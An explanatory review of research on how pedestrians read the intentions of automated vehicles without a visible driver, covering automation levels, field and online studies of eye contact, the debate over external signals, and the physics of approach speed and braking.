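# How automated vehicles show pedestrians what they will do when no driver is visible

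## What pedestrians lose when no driver is visible

Pedestrians who cross a street away from traffic lights have to judge what each approaching car will do, and they can look at the driver, among other things, to do so. In an automated vehicle, meaning one whose automated driving system does all the driving under at least some conditions, the person in the driver's seat may be reading, or the seat may be empty. *Evaluating Strategies for Multimodal Bidirectional Interactions between Pedestrians and AVs* (Clérigo, Schrapel and colleagues, 2026) notes that Waymo already runs taxis with no driver in a limited number of US cities. Researchers have studied how pedestrians can tell what such vehicles will do for about a decade, and they still disagree about whether the vehicles need new equipment to show it.

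### One crossing

Take one person at a kerb, with no lights and no marked crossing, and one car coming towards them. The person wants to know whether the driver has noticed them, whether the car will yield (slow or stop so that they can go first) and, once it has stopped, when it will move off again. They can draw on several sources:

- The rules of the road settle who ought to go first, where the rules are clear. They reveal nothing about whether this driver has looked up. Merat, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *How Do We Study Pedestrian Interaction with Automated Vehicles?*, point out that in some places the rules are not clear, because signs are missing or local habits differ, and there people have to cooperate.
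- Motion cues are what the vehicle's movement reveals: speed, braking, distance, lane position and direction. The literature calls this implicit communication. Braking is good evidence that a car will yield, but it becomes visible only after the car has begun to slow, and a car may also slow for a junction or for somebody further along the street.
- Lamps and the horn are cruder. An indicator shows a planned turn. A flash of the headlights can mean "go ahead" in one place and "stay back" in another. de Winter and Dodou (2022), in *External human–machine interfaces*, observe that drivers have little means of showing whether they intend to hold their speed or reduce it.
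- Driver cues are what a pedestrian can see of the driver: presence, gaze, head movement, nods and hand gestures. A driver who looks at the pedestrian and nods has settled two questions at once, since the pedestrian now knows that the driver has seen them and means to wait. When the driver's eyes go back to the road ahead, the car is probably about to move.

Driver cues often fail because darkness, sunglasses, glare on the windscreen or shadow can hide the driver's eyes. Studies of ordinary traffic are needed to show how much pedestrians rely on those eyes when they can see them. Pedestrians in groups also take cues from each other, whether or not a driver is visible. Chen, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians*, watched groups crossing and found that most people did not look at the traffic once somebody else was on the crosswalk.

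An explicit signal is anything done or shown only to send a message, such as a horn, a flash of the headlights, a gesture or a display. A driver's wave is therefore both a driver cue and an explicit signal. A driver's glance is a driver cue, but whether it is also an explicit signal depends on why the driver looked. Merat and colleagues, like many others, count eye contact as explicit communication. An external signal is a light, display, sound or projection that an automated vehicle uses to send a message to people outside it. Researchers call the equipment an external human-machine interface, or eHMI.

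According to Clérigo and colleagues, pedestrians can still read a vehicle's motion when it has no driver, but they lose acknowledgement aimed at them personally and the chance to signal back. Pedestrians gesture at drivers to stop them, wave them on, hurry them, warn them of an obstacle or ask for help, and they expect somebody to notice. When the driver's seat is empty, they cannot look to a driver to see whether a gesture had any effect.

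### Who is in the seat at levels 3, 4 and 5

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the usual scale for automation, from level 0 (no automation) to level 5. Up to level 2, a person does at least part of the driving and supervises the rest. From level 3 upwards, the automated driving system does all of the driving while it is engaged. The taxonomy counts sounding the horn, signalling and gesturing as part of driving, along with steering, braking and watching the road. By this definition, the system takes over the job of waving pedestrians across at level 3. The taxonomy sets no design requirements, so it doesn't specify how the system should do this.

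Level 2 cars are common, and from the kerb they look much the same as other cars. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a level 2 system, and TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) stresses that the person behind the wheel stays responsible throughout. The software may be braking, but that person has to watch the road and step in when necessary, so it is still useful for a pedestrian to see them looking.

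At level 3, seeing someone in the driver's seat tells a pedestrian much less. A person normally sits there, but SAE International does not count them as a driver while the system is engaged. They are a "fallback-ready user", who must take over when the system issues a request, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. Until then they need only be receptive to a request, which SAE International compares to noticing a ringing telephone without having watched it. Their face can therefore mislead a pedestrian. They may be absorbed in a screen while the car has detected the pedestrian and is about to stop, or they may smile and nod but have no part in deciding whether it stops.

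Merat and colleagues describe earlier trials that deliberately produced the first kind of mismatch. The trials used a Wizard-of-Oz car, one that appears to drive itself while a human really drives it. The apparent driver sat behind a dummy steering wheel on the passenger's side, either asleep or absorbed in a newspaper. Pedestrians did not feel comfortable or safe crossing in front of the car, although a person was in control.

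For now, a pedestrian in a city is unlikely to meet a car driving at level 3, because the level 3 features that carmakers have sold or tested are mostly for motorways. Matta reports in *BYD gegen Mercedes* that BYD is testing several cars at level 3 on Chinese motorways, under a licence that allows 120 km/h, and that a market launch is conceivable around 2028. Matta also reports that Mercedes-Benz has dropped its level 3 Drive Pilot from the new S-Class.

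At level 4 the system also handles its own failures, so nobody aboard needs to be ready to take over. It does this only within set conditions, such as a mapped district, certain weather or certain hours. Everyone in the vehicle is then a passenger, even someone in the driver's seat. Level 5 removes these conditions, so the system can drive wherever and whenever a human driver could. For pedestrians, the main difference is that they meet empty driver's seats only in particular areas at level 4, where they can get used to them, but could meet them on any road at level 5.

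A driverless vehicle is an automated vehicle with nobody in the driver's seat. SAE International's term "driverless operation" is broader, because it also covers trips on which the person in that seat is only a passenger. The difference matters to pedestrians. When the seat is empty, they can see that no driver will nod to them, but they may mistake a passenger in that seat for the driver.

### Not knowing who is in control

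The same car can also be driven by a person at one time and by its automated system at another. SAE International assigns a level to the feature in use, so one car may be at level 0 on the way to the motorway and at level 4 once it gets there. Some vehicles can make complete trips either way. Tesla's plans would bring this to ordinary streets. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that the company aims to add customers' own cars to its robotaxi fleet in the second quarter of 2027. A pedestrian could then see a neighbour drive past in the morning and the same car return in the afternoon with nobody in it.

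Remote driving muddies things further. A person elsewhere may steer and brake a vehicle over a wireless link, and SAE International does not count this as automation at all. Remote assistance is different again, because there a distant helper gives the system information or advice and the system goes on driving. From the kerb, one sight can fit several arrangements:

| In the driver's seat | Who or what may be driving |
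| --- | --- |
| A person watching the road | That person, with or without driver assistance (levels 0 to 2); or the automated driving system, with the person on call (level 3) or riding as a passenger (levels 4 and 5) |
| A person looking away | An inattentive driver (levels 0 to 2); or the automated driving system (levels 3 to 5) |
| Nobody | The automated driving system, usually at level 4 or 5; or a remote driver |

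De Winter and Dodou call the resulting problem mode confusion, a term from aviation, where pilots have caused accidents by doing what was right for one mode while the autopilot was in another. Pedestrians have a milder version when they cannot tell whether a car is driving itself, and so do not know whether to expect it to react to them. De Winter and Dodou think this matters most when something looks wrong, for instance when a car hesitates and neither it nor the pedestrian moves, or when the person at the wheel is on the phone.

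Chen and colleagues found that some of the pedestrians they observed could not tell that a vehicle was automated. They recommend an automation marker lamp, which shows only that the automated driving system is in control. SAE International also recommends this lamp. It would clear up the uncertainty in the top two rows of the table, but it would not show whether the system had detected anyone.

### Three things a pedestrian may want to know

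The questions at the kerb sort into three, and much confusion in this field comes from running them together.

Automation adds the question of who is driving, which pedestrians did not have to ask when it was always the person behind the wheel. Roof sensors, stickers and an empty seat give partial clues, but de Winter and Dodou state that their review does not cover how such features affect pedestrians.

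When no driver is visible, pedestrians lose the glance that used to tell them they had been seen. The vehicle's motion is a poor substitute. If the car slows, pedestrians can infer that it has probably detected them, but it may be slowing for something else, and before it slows they have nothing to infer from. People seem to miss this information. Merat and colleagues report interviews with 664 people in Greece, France and Switzerland who had met slow automated vehicles in shared spaces. Of the messages such a vehicle might give, they gave the highest rating to the one that it had detected them. A trained operator rode in the vehicles for safety, so they were not empty, and the interviews recorded what people wanted, which may differ from what would help them cross.

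Pedestrians have to judge whether the vehicle will yield and when it will move off again. Its motion is most useful for these judgments, because a car that has nearly stopped in front of someone leaves little doubt that it is yielding. Pedestrians are less sure earlier, while the car is still some way off and has not begun to brake, and later, when it is standing still and may start at any moment.

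An external signal can address any of the three. De Winter and Dodou add a fourth use, cooperation, such as a display on the rear that warns the driver behind that people are crossing. A signal may address one question well without helping with the others, so whether external signals help depends on which question they are meant to address.

### The dispute in outline

One view is that removing the driver leaves a "social interaction void". On this view, people in traffic settle who goes first partly by looking and gesturing, so a vehicle that cannot do this needs a substitute. De Winter and Dodou collect further arguments for signals. An automated vehicle plans its next moves and could display them before its motion reveals them, which no human driver can do well. Pedestrians also like having signals, and they can misread a vehicle's motion because people misjudge speeds and gaps.

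Others argue that automated vehicles don't need new signals to make up for the missing driver. Drivers and pedestrians seldom use explicit signals now, and pedestrians often cannot see the driver anyway, so they cross safely by watching how the car moves. Signals would also create problems. Designers have proposed dozens of incompatible kinds and have not agreed on colour, wording or whom a message addresses when several people are waiting. More lights on the street could distract people, and pedestrians who have learned to trust a signal may stop checking what the vehicle does, which researchers call overreliance.

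A person could accept that today's pedestrians barely use driver cues and still want vehicles to show their plans early, because the aim would be to improve on present traffic, not to replace something lost. De Winter and Dodou consider the loss modest, saying that an absent or distracted driver "is not disastrous" but may leave the pedestrian uncertain. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviewed 620 publications and concluded that the question should be when signals are necessary, for whom, and in which form, rather than whether they are necessary. That seems right, but it makes the question harder to test, because a result from one kind of street and one group of people cannot be assumed to apply to others.

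### Why the method matters

Results depend heavily on the test method. Tran and colleagues cite an earlier review that found virtual-reality experiments tend to give clear results in favour of external signals, while tests with physical prototypes and Wizard-of-Oz cars give more varied and sometimes inconclusive ones. Laboratory studies also mostly measure reaction times and errors, whereas studies in real traffic often ask people for their opinions.

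Whether a driver's absence appears to matter to pedestrians can depend on the measure used, even within a single experiment. Merat and colleagues had participants in virtual-reality headsets decide whether to cross in front of a car travelling at 30 mph. The car had an attentive driver, a driver looking down, or no driver. Participants' crossing behaviour was the same in all three conditions, although a check at the end confirmed that they could make out whether a driver was there. Their questionnaire answers about control and risk did differ, with the attentive driver rated above the other two.

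Few studies directly test what pedestrians lose when no driver is visible. Of the 563 publications that deal mainly with external signals, Tran and colleagues found 11 on whether a driver is visible and 10 set where automated vehicles already operate or are on trial on public roads. They considered pooling the results statistically but decided against it because studies used the same label for different measurements and many did not report effect sizes. A single average would mix behavior on real streets, behavior in virtual reality, and interview answers. It is safer to consider each kind of evidence separately, starting with ordinary traffic, where the driver is still in the seat and observers can count how often pedestrians look at the driver.

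## How much pedestrians use driver cues in ordinary traffic

Road authorities in California, Arizona and Alberta advise pedestrians to make eye contact with drivers before crossing. If pedestrians rely on eye contact, an empty driver's seat removes an important cue. It is hard to find out whether they do, because an observer on the pavement can see a pedestrian's head turn towards a car but can rarely tell whether their eyes met the driver's.

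### Six crossings in three cities

interACT, a research project funded by the European Union, sent observers to six crossings without traffic lights: one in Leeds, one in Athens and four in Munich. Drivers had priority at five of them, and pedestrians at the sixth, a zebra crossing. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today’s traffic*, describe the procedure. Two observers stood together and picked the next pedestrian who seemed likely to cross in front of an approaching vehicle. One watched the pedestrian, the other watched the driver and vehicle, and both described aloud what they saw. Afterwards they filled in a checklist of 99 possible events, covering the time from the pedestrian's last few metres on the pavement until they reached the other side. The team made 989 observations and kept the 701 in which a pedestrian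 and a vehicle reached the same piece of road at about the same time.

No driver honked, and two flashed their headlights. About 4% of the drivers whose hands the observers could see made a gesture, as did about 6% of pedestrians. Most pedestrians (89%) looked towards the approaching vehicle or its driver, but the checklist did not separate the two.

| Site | Encounters | Pedestrian looked towards vehicle or driver | Drivers who gestured, of those with visible hands | Vehicle slowed for that pedestrian |
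| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leeds, intersection | 200 | 88% | 3 of 138 | 30% |
| Athens, intersection | 211 | 86% | 5 of 168 | 17% |
| Munich, intersection | 107 | 88% | 5 of 50 | 21% |
| Munich, traffic island | 87 | 98% | 3 of 53 | 11% |
| Munich, jaywalking spot | 25 | 80% | no hands visible | 0% |
| Munich, zebra crossing | 71 | 93% | 3 of 66 | 73% |

Drivers seem to wave seldom even when they yield. The zebra crossing is the best check on this, because nearly three quarters of the vehicles there slowed for the pedestrian, and still only three drivers gestured. The 4% figure alone does not rule out a much higher rate among drivers who yield, because in most of these encounters the vehicle never slowed for the pedestrian (last column), and a driver who is not yielding has no reason to wave anyone across.

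All the sites were on roads with a 50 km/h limit, though one had a 30 km/h arm. Lee and colleagues expect explicit signals to be more common where limits are lower, where people meet at short range, or where neither side is moving. They also avoided rush hour, because the observers could not follow two individuals in dense traffic. People are likely to negotiate with eye contact and hand gestures in crawling traffic, so leaving out rush hour probably lowered the count.

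A bigger gap is that the checklist doesn't record eye contact. The team removed an entry for clear eye contact after a pilot because observers could not judge it with any certainty. The published counts also have no category for a driver's nod. So the finding that explicit communication is rare covers horns, headlights and hand gestures, but not eye contact, the driver cue that people mention most.

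Dey and Terken (2017), in *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, reached a similar conclusion from video of busy places where people had to negotiate. They judged explicit communication "rare to non-existent" and thought eye contact played no major role. Video may miss some signals, though. Madigan, Lee and Merat (2021), in *Validating a Methodology for Understanding Pedestrian – Vehicle Interactions*, had a second pair of coders score 50 of the Leeds encounters from a rooftop camera, using the same checklist as the observers on the street. The two sets of codes agreed 82% of the time, but the street observers recorded looks and gestures more often, probably because they could see faces and could see the driver in more cases. Both methods found very few explicit signals, so the main result holds, but low counts of looks in video studies are less reliable.

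### What pedestrians report

After some of the crossings in Leeds and Athens and at the Munich intersection, Lee and colleagues asked pedestrians what information they had just used. In Leeds and Athens, people ticked more items about the vehicle, such as its speed and distance, than about the driver, and about half said they had used nothing from the driver. In Munich, about a fifth said this, and the numbers of vehicle and driver items ticked did not differ significantly, but only 14 people were asked there.

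These answers show that motion cues come first for many pedestrians, and that roughly half of the people in Leeds and Athens thought they had used the driver in some way. The scoring makes it harder to compare the influence of vehicle and driver cues. Lee and colleagues computed the share of options each person ticked, out of seven for the vehicle and fewer for the driver. This measures how many kinds of cue a person noticed, which may differ from how much each cue influenced the decision to cross. Somebody who glanced at speed and distance but crossed only because the driver nodded would score higher on vehicle information.

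How often people report making eye contact also depends on the question. Lee and colleagues asked pedestrians about a crossing they had just made, and 27% said they had used eye contact to show the driver that they meant to cross. AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019), in *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, asked people online whether they try to make eye contact when they use a crosswalk without traffic lights, and 66% said yes. The figures don't contradict each other, since the second question was about a habit. They suggest that people remember making eye contact more often than they do, or at least that they try more often than they succeed.

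### Whether a pedestrian can see the driver

AlAdawy and colleagues suspected that most pedestrians who seek eye contact cannot get it because they cannot see through the windscreen. To test this, they photographed a Lincoln MKZ from a standing adult's eye height, at six distances from 5 to 30 metres and in nine lighting conditions, including sunshine from either side, glare, tree shadow and night. The driver looked ahead in some pictures and at the camera in others, and in the rest the driver's seat was empty.

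Two online experiments followed, each with 180 people. Each person saw twelve pictures, all in the same lighting. In one experiment participants said whether there was a driver, and in the other they said where the driver was looking. They could also answer that they couldn't see.

For the driver's presence, 71% of answers were "I can't see". For the driver's gaze, the figure was 87%. Distance made a large difference:

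- About 60% of answers about the driver's presence were "I can't see" at 10 metres, and about 90% at 25 metres. Only at 5 metres was this not the commonest answer.
- For gaze, 60% of people could not tell at 5 metres, and 91% could not tell at 15 metres.

Participants who thought they could see into the car were right about whether a driver was present 80% of the time, but right about the driver's gaze only 60% of the time. Guessing between "ahead" and "at the camera" would have been right about 50% of the time. Before the test, 79% of participants believed that pedestrians can see through a windscreen and make eye contact. Afterwards, 53% did.

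AlAdawy and colleagues suggest why so many people believe they rely on eye contact. A pedestrian looks at the windscreen, the car slows, and the pedestrian concludes that the driver saw them looking. The pedestrian learned what they needed to know from the car's motion, but afterwards credits the eye contact.

On a street, unlike in a still photograph, reflections slide across the glass as the car moves, so a pedestrian who cannot see in at one moment may be able to half a second later. A turning head or a lifting hand is also easier to notice than a still face. Eyes adjust to a dark interior, whereas a photograph has a single exposure, and two eyes at the kerb get depth that a screen cannot give. The participants also saw only one car model, with one kind of glass, on whatever screens they had at home. These differences suggest that the photographs make drivers look harder to see than they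 are, but the experiment does not show by how much. The overall percentages also average nine lighting conditions as if each were equally common, which is not the case on any street.

The inference from what pedestrians can see to how they decide to cross is weaker. AlAdawy and colleagues point out that a car doing 20 mph covers the last 30 metres in 3.3 seconds, which they consider too short for most people to start crossing. By that reasoning, anyone who crosses must have decided earlier, before the driver came into view. This holds for a car that keeps its speed, but a pedestrian who waits for a car to yield decides later, when the car is close and slow. AlAdawy and colleagues set out to explain this second case, in which cars slow for a pedestrian.

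### Slow cars at short range

*Gaze patterns in pedestrian interaction with vehicles* (2019) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which 26 people faced a human-driven car that approached, slowed and yielded. While the car was far off, they looked at the surroundings or at the road in front of it. As it came nearer, their gaze moved gradually to the windscreen. So people do look for the driver once the car is close enough that they have some chance of seeing one. The eye tracker recorded only where they looked, so it is unclear whether they saw a face or whether it changed what they did.

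More recent papers describe the same order. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that pedestrians first judge speed, distance and gaps, then look for eye contact or a gesture to confirm their judgement, especially when the situation is ambiguous. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) adds that pedestrians often take a low approach speed as a sign that the vehicle is yielding, particularly when it is close. Both papers summarise older observations, so neither adds new evidence about how pedestrians use drivers' faces.

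If people look for confirmation when a situation is ambiguous, driver cues should be more common where nobody has clear priority, such as in a car park. In *Road user interactions in a shared space setting*, Uttley, Lee and colleagues (2020) used a version of the interACT checklist to record 66 encounters between pedestrians and drivers at a station car park in Leeds, where vehicles generally moved at less than 25 km/h. They collected the data over four days in December 2017.

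Gestures were about three times as common as they were at the six crossings. Pedestrians gestured with their hands in 17% of encounters, and so did 6 of the 52 drivers (12%) whose hands the observers could see, mostly to say thank you or to indicate who should go. The difference is in the expected direction, but the figure for drivers is based on only six who gestured.

Pedestrians in the car park looked towards the driver or vehicle in 65% of encounters. The observers were sure that the pedestrian had looked directly at the driver in 32% of encounters, so the 65% is not a rate of eye contact. In the rest of the 65%, they could tell only that the pedestrian had looked in that direction. The 65% is lower than the 89% at the crossings. Uttley and colleagues think this may be because people in a car park assume drivers will be careful.

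Cameras on both people could replace this guesswork. *Supplementary data for the paper 'Towards the detection of driver–pedestrian eye contact'* (2022) describes a method that measures where the pedestrian and the driver are looking, and counts eye contact when each person's gaze falls within 4 degrees of the other's eyes. The method correctly separated all trials with eye contact from those without. However, the trials were arranged, and a researcher would need to fit both people with equipment to use the method on an ordinary street.

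### What a visible glance does

*The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety* (Onkhar, Bazilinskyy and colleagues, 2022) tested how much a driver's glance matters when pedestrians can see it. Many earlier experiments had compared a driver who made eye contact with one who was reading a newspaper or talking on the phone, which makes it impossible to tell whether the eye contact reassured people or the distraction alarmed them. The 2022 study kept the driver attentive throughout and varied only the timing of his head turn towards the pedestrian.

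In an online study, 1,835 participants watched 13 animated videos twice each, from the viewpoint of someone at the kerb. A small car approached at 13.2 km/h. In 11 of the videos it began to brake about 20 metres away, stopped for about five seconds and drove off. In the other two it didn't yield. Participants held down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross.

When the car stopped, 31% of people were holding the key to show they felt safe if the driver had not yet looked at them, compared with 50% if he had turned to look as the car began to brake. A driver who turned to look when braking began also reassured people more than one who had been looking all along, which suggests that they responded partly to the turn of the head. A driver who looked away once the car had stopped made people feel less safe than one who had never looked at them, presumably because they expected the car to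 move off.

The car's motion still mattered more than eye contact. Eye contact had no significant effect before the car began to brake, and little effect when the car didn't yield. When a stopped car pulled away, most people released the key whatever the driver was doing, but they were a little slower if he was still looking at them, so eye contact could delay the right reaction.

The measure was how safe people felt, which has often differed from how they behaved around drivers. Onkhar and colleagues list two Wizard-of-Oz trials, by Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues and by Faas and colleagues, that found no significant difference between attentive and distracted drivers in when pedestrians chose to cross. In the trial by Faas and colleagues, though, people said they felt safer when the driver made eye contact.

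The videos also made eye contact easier to see than it would be on the street. Their narrow field of view enlarged the car, and almost everybody noticed the eye contact in most of the videos that included it, even though the car's front stopped more than 12 metres from the viewer. In AlAdawy and colleagues' photographs, most people could not read a driver's gaze at around that distance. The two experiments suggest that a glance from a yielding driver has a sizeable effect on people who can see it, but that many pedestrians 12 metres away could not.

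### Speed and distance together

The two bodies of evidence look opposed until one works out how long a pedestrian has once the driver comes into view. Time to arrival, which is the car's distance from the crossing point divided by its current speed, gives a rough answer:

| Speed | Where it applies | From 30 m | From 15 m | From 5 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 km/h | speed limit at the six crossings | 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 0.4 s |
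| 25 km/h | upper end of usual speeds in the car park | 4.3 s | 2.2 s | 0.7 s |
| 13.2 km/h | the animated car before braking | 8.2 s | 4.1 s | 1.4 s |

At 50 km/h, a pedestrian who can first make out the driver at 15 metres has about one second left, and must already have decided from the car's motion or be waiting for it to pass. At 13 km/h the pedestrian has four seconds, and a driver's presence or raised hand could well affect the decision. Most people viewing the photographs could not make out the direction of the driver's eyes even at 5 metres, and a car that close has to be almost stationary before a pedestrian has time to use this cue. A glance should therefore matter mostly when a car has nearly stopped or is standing still. This fits the eye-tracking result, in which people turned to the windscreen late, and Onkhar and colleagues' result, in which eye contact made a difference only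 after braking began.

Speed and distance don't fully explain when people use driver cues. The posted limit is only a rough guide to how fast cars go, and Madigan and colleagues note that in almost half of their 50 Leeds encounters the vehicle was moving slowly after a turn. Drivers there still hardly gestured. Uttley and colleagues suggest that ambiguity matters as well as speed, since people have a reason to wave only if it's unclear who should go. At a junction with a known rule, pedestrians may not need a driver to explain why a car is slow. Neither street study recorded the car's speed and distance at the moment the pedestrian looked, so nobody has yet tested ambiguity against speed and distance on the same encounters.

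### Looking in order to be seen

A pedestrian may also look at a driver to influence them, which AlAdawy and colleagues stress is different from looking in order to see. This can work even if the pedestrian sees only reflections. In a field experiment they cite, Guéguen, Meineri and Eyssartier (2015) had a pedestrian at a crossing look either into drivers' eyes or above their heads, and significantly more drivers stopped when the pedestrian looked them in the eyes. Onkhar and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Ren, Jiang and Wang (2016), in which drivers braked earlier and approached more slowly when staged pedestrians made eye contact. Drivers also respond to hand gestures. According to Uttley and colleagues, drivers at ten uncontrolled crosswalks in the United States gave way to about 12% of pedestrians, and to as many as 45% when the pedestrian raised a hand or held out an arm.

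Eye contact matters, and researchers sometimes cite these experiments as evidence of that, but the experiments measured how drivers respond to a pedestrian's stare. They provide little evidence about how much a pedestrian learns from the driver's face. When the driver's seat is empty, a stare works only if the automated driving system detects it and responds.

The effect may also be smaller away from marked crossings. In the Leeds car park, pedestrians who looked towards the vehicle took priority about as often as those who didn't (67% and 61%), but drivers behaved differently. When the pedestrian had not looked, 15 of 23 drivers slowed without stopping. When the pedestrian had looked, 12 of 43 did so, and most of the rest either stopped or kept their speed. Uttley and colleagues suggest that a look prompts the driver to commit to stopping or continuing, while a pedestrian who doesn't look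 leaves the driver unsure. They could not control for where the pedestrian was standing, which might also explain the difference, because a driver will stop for someone directly in front of the car wherever that person is looking.

### Differences between countries

How often drivers yield varies widely from place to place, and so does how much pedestrians can learn from a driver's face. Uttley and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which pedestrians went first in 5% of encounters at a Swedish zebra crossing on a 50 km/h road. They also cite an average of 54% at 37 intersections in India. In their own car park study, pedestrians went first in 78% of the encounters in which somebody took priority. These studies differ in the kind of road as well as the country, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of national habits and road layout.

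Onkhar and colleagues showed participants from 64 countries identical videos, so road layout cannot explain differences between countries. People from Venezuela, the United States, Russia, India and Egypt ranked the driver's behaviours by intuitiveness in nearly the same order. The share of time they held the key ranged from 33% in the United States and Egypt to 47% in Russia, though the researchers suspect that some participants misunderstood the task. Sample sizes also varied widely, from 1,098 people from Venezuela to fewer than 60 each from India and Egypt.

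At the interACT sites, about 38% of pedestrians at the Leeds and Athens intersections crossed without stopping first, against 3% at the Munich intersection. This may not be a national difference, because 83% of the pedestrians observed in Leeds were young adults near a university, against 24% in Athens and 55% in Munich. The share of vehicles that slowed for the pedestrian ranged from 17% to 30% across the intersections in the three cities, but within Munich it ranged from none at the jaywalking spot to 73% at the zebra crossing.

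## How speed, acceleration and direction reveal intent

Pedestrians who have to decide whether to cross before they can see a driver rely on the car's motion. Part of what they can learn from it can be calculated, and the rest depends on how well people see changes in speed.

### Time to arrival and the braking needed to stop

A car at distance d from the crossing point, moving at speed v, has a time to arrival of d/v. If it brakes steadily at a rate a, it travels v²/2a before it stops, so it must brake at a rate of at least v²/2d to stop within d. For a car 40 m away at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the time to arrival is 2.9 seconds and the braking needed is 2.4 m/s², as in an ordinary stop.

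Time to arrival shows whether a pedestrian can cross even if the car does not yield. Whether the car can still yield depends on how hard it would have to brake. If this car holds its speed for two more seconds, it will be 12.2 m away and would have to brake at 7.9 m/s², which is an emergency stop. By then a pedestrian can rule out an ordinary yield, whatever the driver or the automated system intended.

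Walking across a 3.5 m lane at 1.4 m/s takes 2.5 seconds, so a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car at 40 m has 0.4 seconds to spare. Real crossings tend to be slower. Tian, Markkula and colleagues (2022) measured average times of 2.9 to 3.5 seconds for a lane of that width in a walk-in simulator, in *Explaining unsafe pedestrian road crossing behaviours using a Psychophysics-based gap acceptance model*.

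### What reaches the eye

A pedestrian at the kerb cannot measure an approaching car's speed but can see the car appear to grow. A car of width W at distance d, approaching at speed v, fills a visual angle of about W/d radians (a radian is about 57 degrees), and this angle grows at a rate of about Wv/d². Researchers call this growth looming. At constant speed, halving the distance quadruples the rate of growth, so the car seems to grow slowly for a long time and then very fast.

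The short formulas treat the pedestrian as standing straight in front of the car. Tian and colleagues worked out the exact geometry for someone beside the lane, who also sees part of the car's side. For a car at 30 mph, looming rises slowly as the car approaches from 100 m to 20 m, then climbs above 2 radians per second, and falls over the last metre. The short formulas are good enough beyond about 20 m but only approximate closer in.

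For a car of width W at distance d and speed v, dividing the visual angle by its rate of growth gives (W/d) ÷ (Wv/d²) = d/v, which is the time to arrival. The width cancels out, so a pedestrian could in principle judge time to arrival without knowing the car's size, distance or speed. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) traces this result to the psychologist David Lee, who called the ratio tau.

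The rate at which tau changes also indicates whether the car is braking hard enough to stop. If the car holds its speed, tau falls by one second every second. If it brakes at a rate a, tau changes by −1 + ad/v² each second, which equals −0.5 when the braking is just enough to stop at the crossing point. A pedestrian who could see tau falling by less than half a second per second would know that the car will stop in time if it keeps braking as hard.

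### Two cars, one of them braking

Take a car 1.8 m wide at 50 km/h, 40 m away. It either holds its speed or starts to brake at 2.5 m/s².

| Time | Holding speed: distance | Time to arrival | Looming (rad/s) | Braking: distance | Time to arrival | Looming (rad/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 40 m | 2.9 s | 0.016 | 40 m | 2.9 s | 0.016 |
| 1 s | 26.1 m | 1.9 s | 0.037 | 27.4 m | 2.4 s | 0.027 |
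| 2 s | 12.2 m | 0.9 s | 0.167 | 17.2 m | 1.9 s | 0.054 |
| 3 s | passed | | | 9.6 m | 1.5 s | 0.125 |
| 4 s | passed | | | 4.4 m | 1.1 s | 0.35 |

The braking car will stop 1.4 m short of the crossing point after 5.6 seconds. Until shortly before then, it looks as if it is driving at the pedestrian. Its looming roughly doubles every second, and its time to arrival falls for four and a half seconds and then rises.

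After 0.4 seconds if the car holds its speed, or 0.8 seconds if it brakes, its time to arrival is less than the 2.5 seconds needed to cross. Anyone who steps out after that is relying on the car to keep braking. Many people wait for better evidence that it will give way. *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival* (Schwartz and Gronier, 2025) summarises an observational study at a zebra crossing without lights, where 46% of pedestrians waited until vehicles had stopped and 18% until they had slowed. In another 34% of cases, the vehicles did not give way.

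### Why braking is harder to see than distance

A pedestrian can judge distance roughly from a single look. Judging speed takes at least two looks, and judging braking takes a comparison of two speeds, so the errors in each look accumulate. The visible effect of braking is also small. A car braking at a rate a is ½at² short of where it would have been at constant speed. At 2.5 m/s², that is 0.3 m after half a second and 1.25 m after one second. In the example, the visual angles of a braking car and one holding its speed differ by only about 0.2 degrees after one second, when each car fills about 4 degrees.

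Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, give a way to estimate the errors. They assume that people judge a car's distance from its angle below the horizon, and that they perceive this angle with some error. If that error were a tenth of a degree, someone whose eyes are 1.6 m above the ground would misjudge the distance of a car 40 m away by about 1.7 m, and of a car 10 m away by about 0.1 m. Distance estimates are therefore less accurate when the car is farther away, which is when early warning of a yield would be most useful.

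Pedestrians may not perceive a car's braking directly. Tzigieras's (2025) doctoral thesis models pedestrians who revise their beliefs about what a car is doing as it approaches. One version of the model uses deceleration itself, and the other uses the rate of change of tau, which Tzigieras considers a more plausible visual input.

In a questionnaire reported in *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), participants rated yielding behaviour the most important motion cue on average (4.60), ahead of speed (4.48) and distance (4.28). Time to arrival came last, at 3.80. They may well feel that they see a car yield when they are inferring it from speed and distance. Age also matters, as *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models* reports that elderly pedestrians rely more on distance than on time and that children struggle to detect fast-approaching vehicles.

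### Turning, pulling out and moving within the lane

A car slowing for a corner looks at first like a car that is yielding. If a tight turn requires 18 km/h, a car braking from 50 km/h at 2.5 m/s² takes 3.6 seconds and 34 m to reach that speed, and throughout that time it can move exactly like one stopping for a pedestrian. Only the indicator and, later, the change in heading distinguish the two. It is dangerous for someone crossing the side road to assume that a slowing car is yielding, because it may be about to turn across their path.

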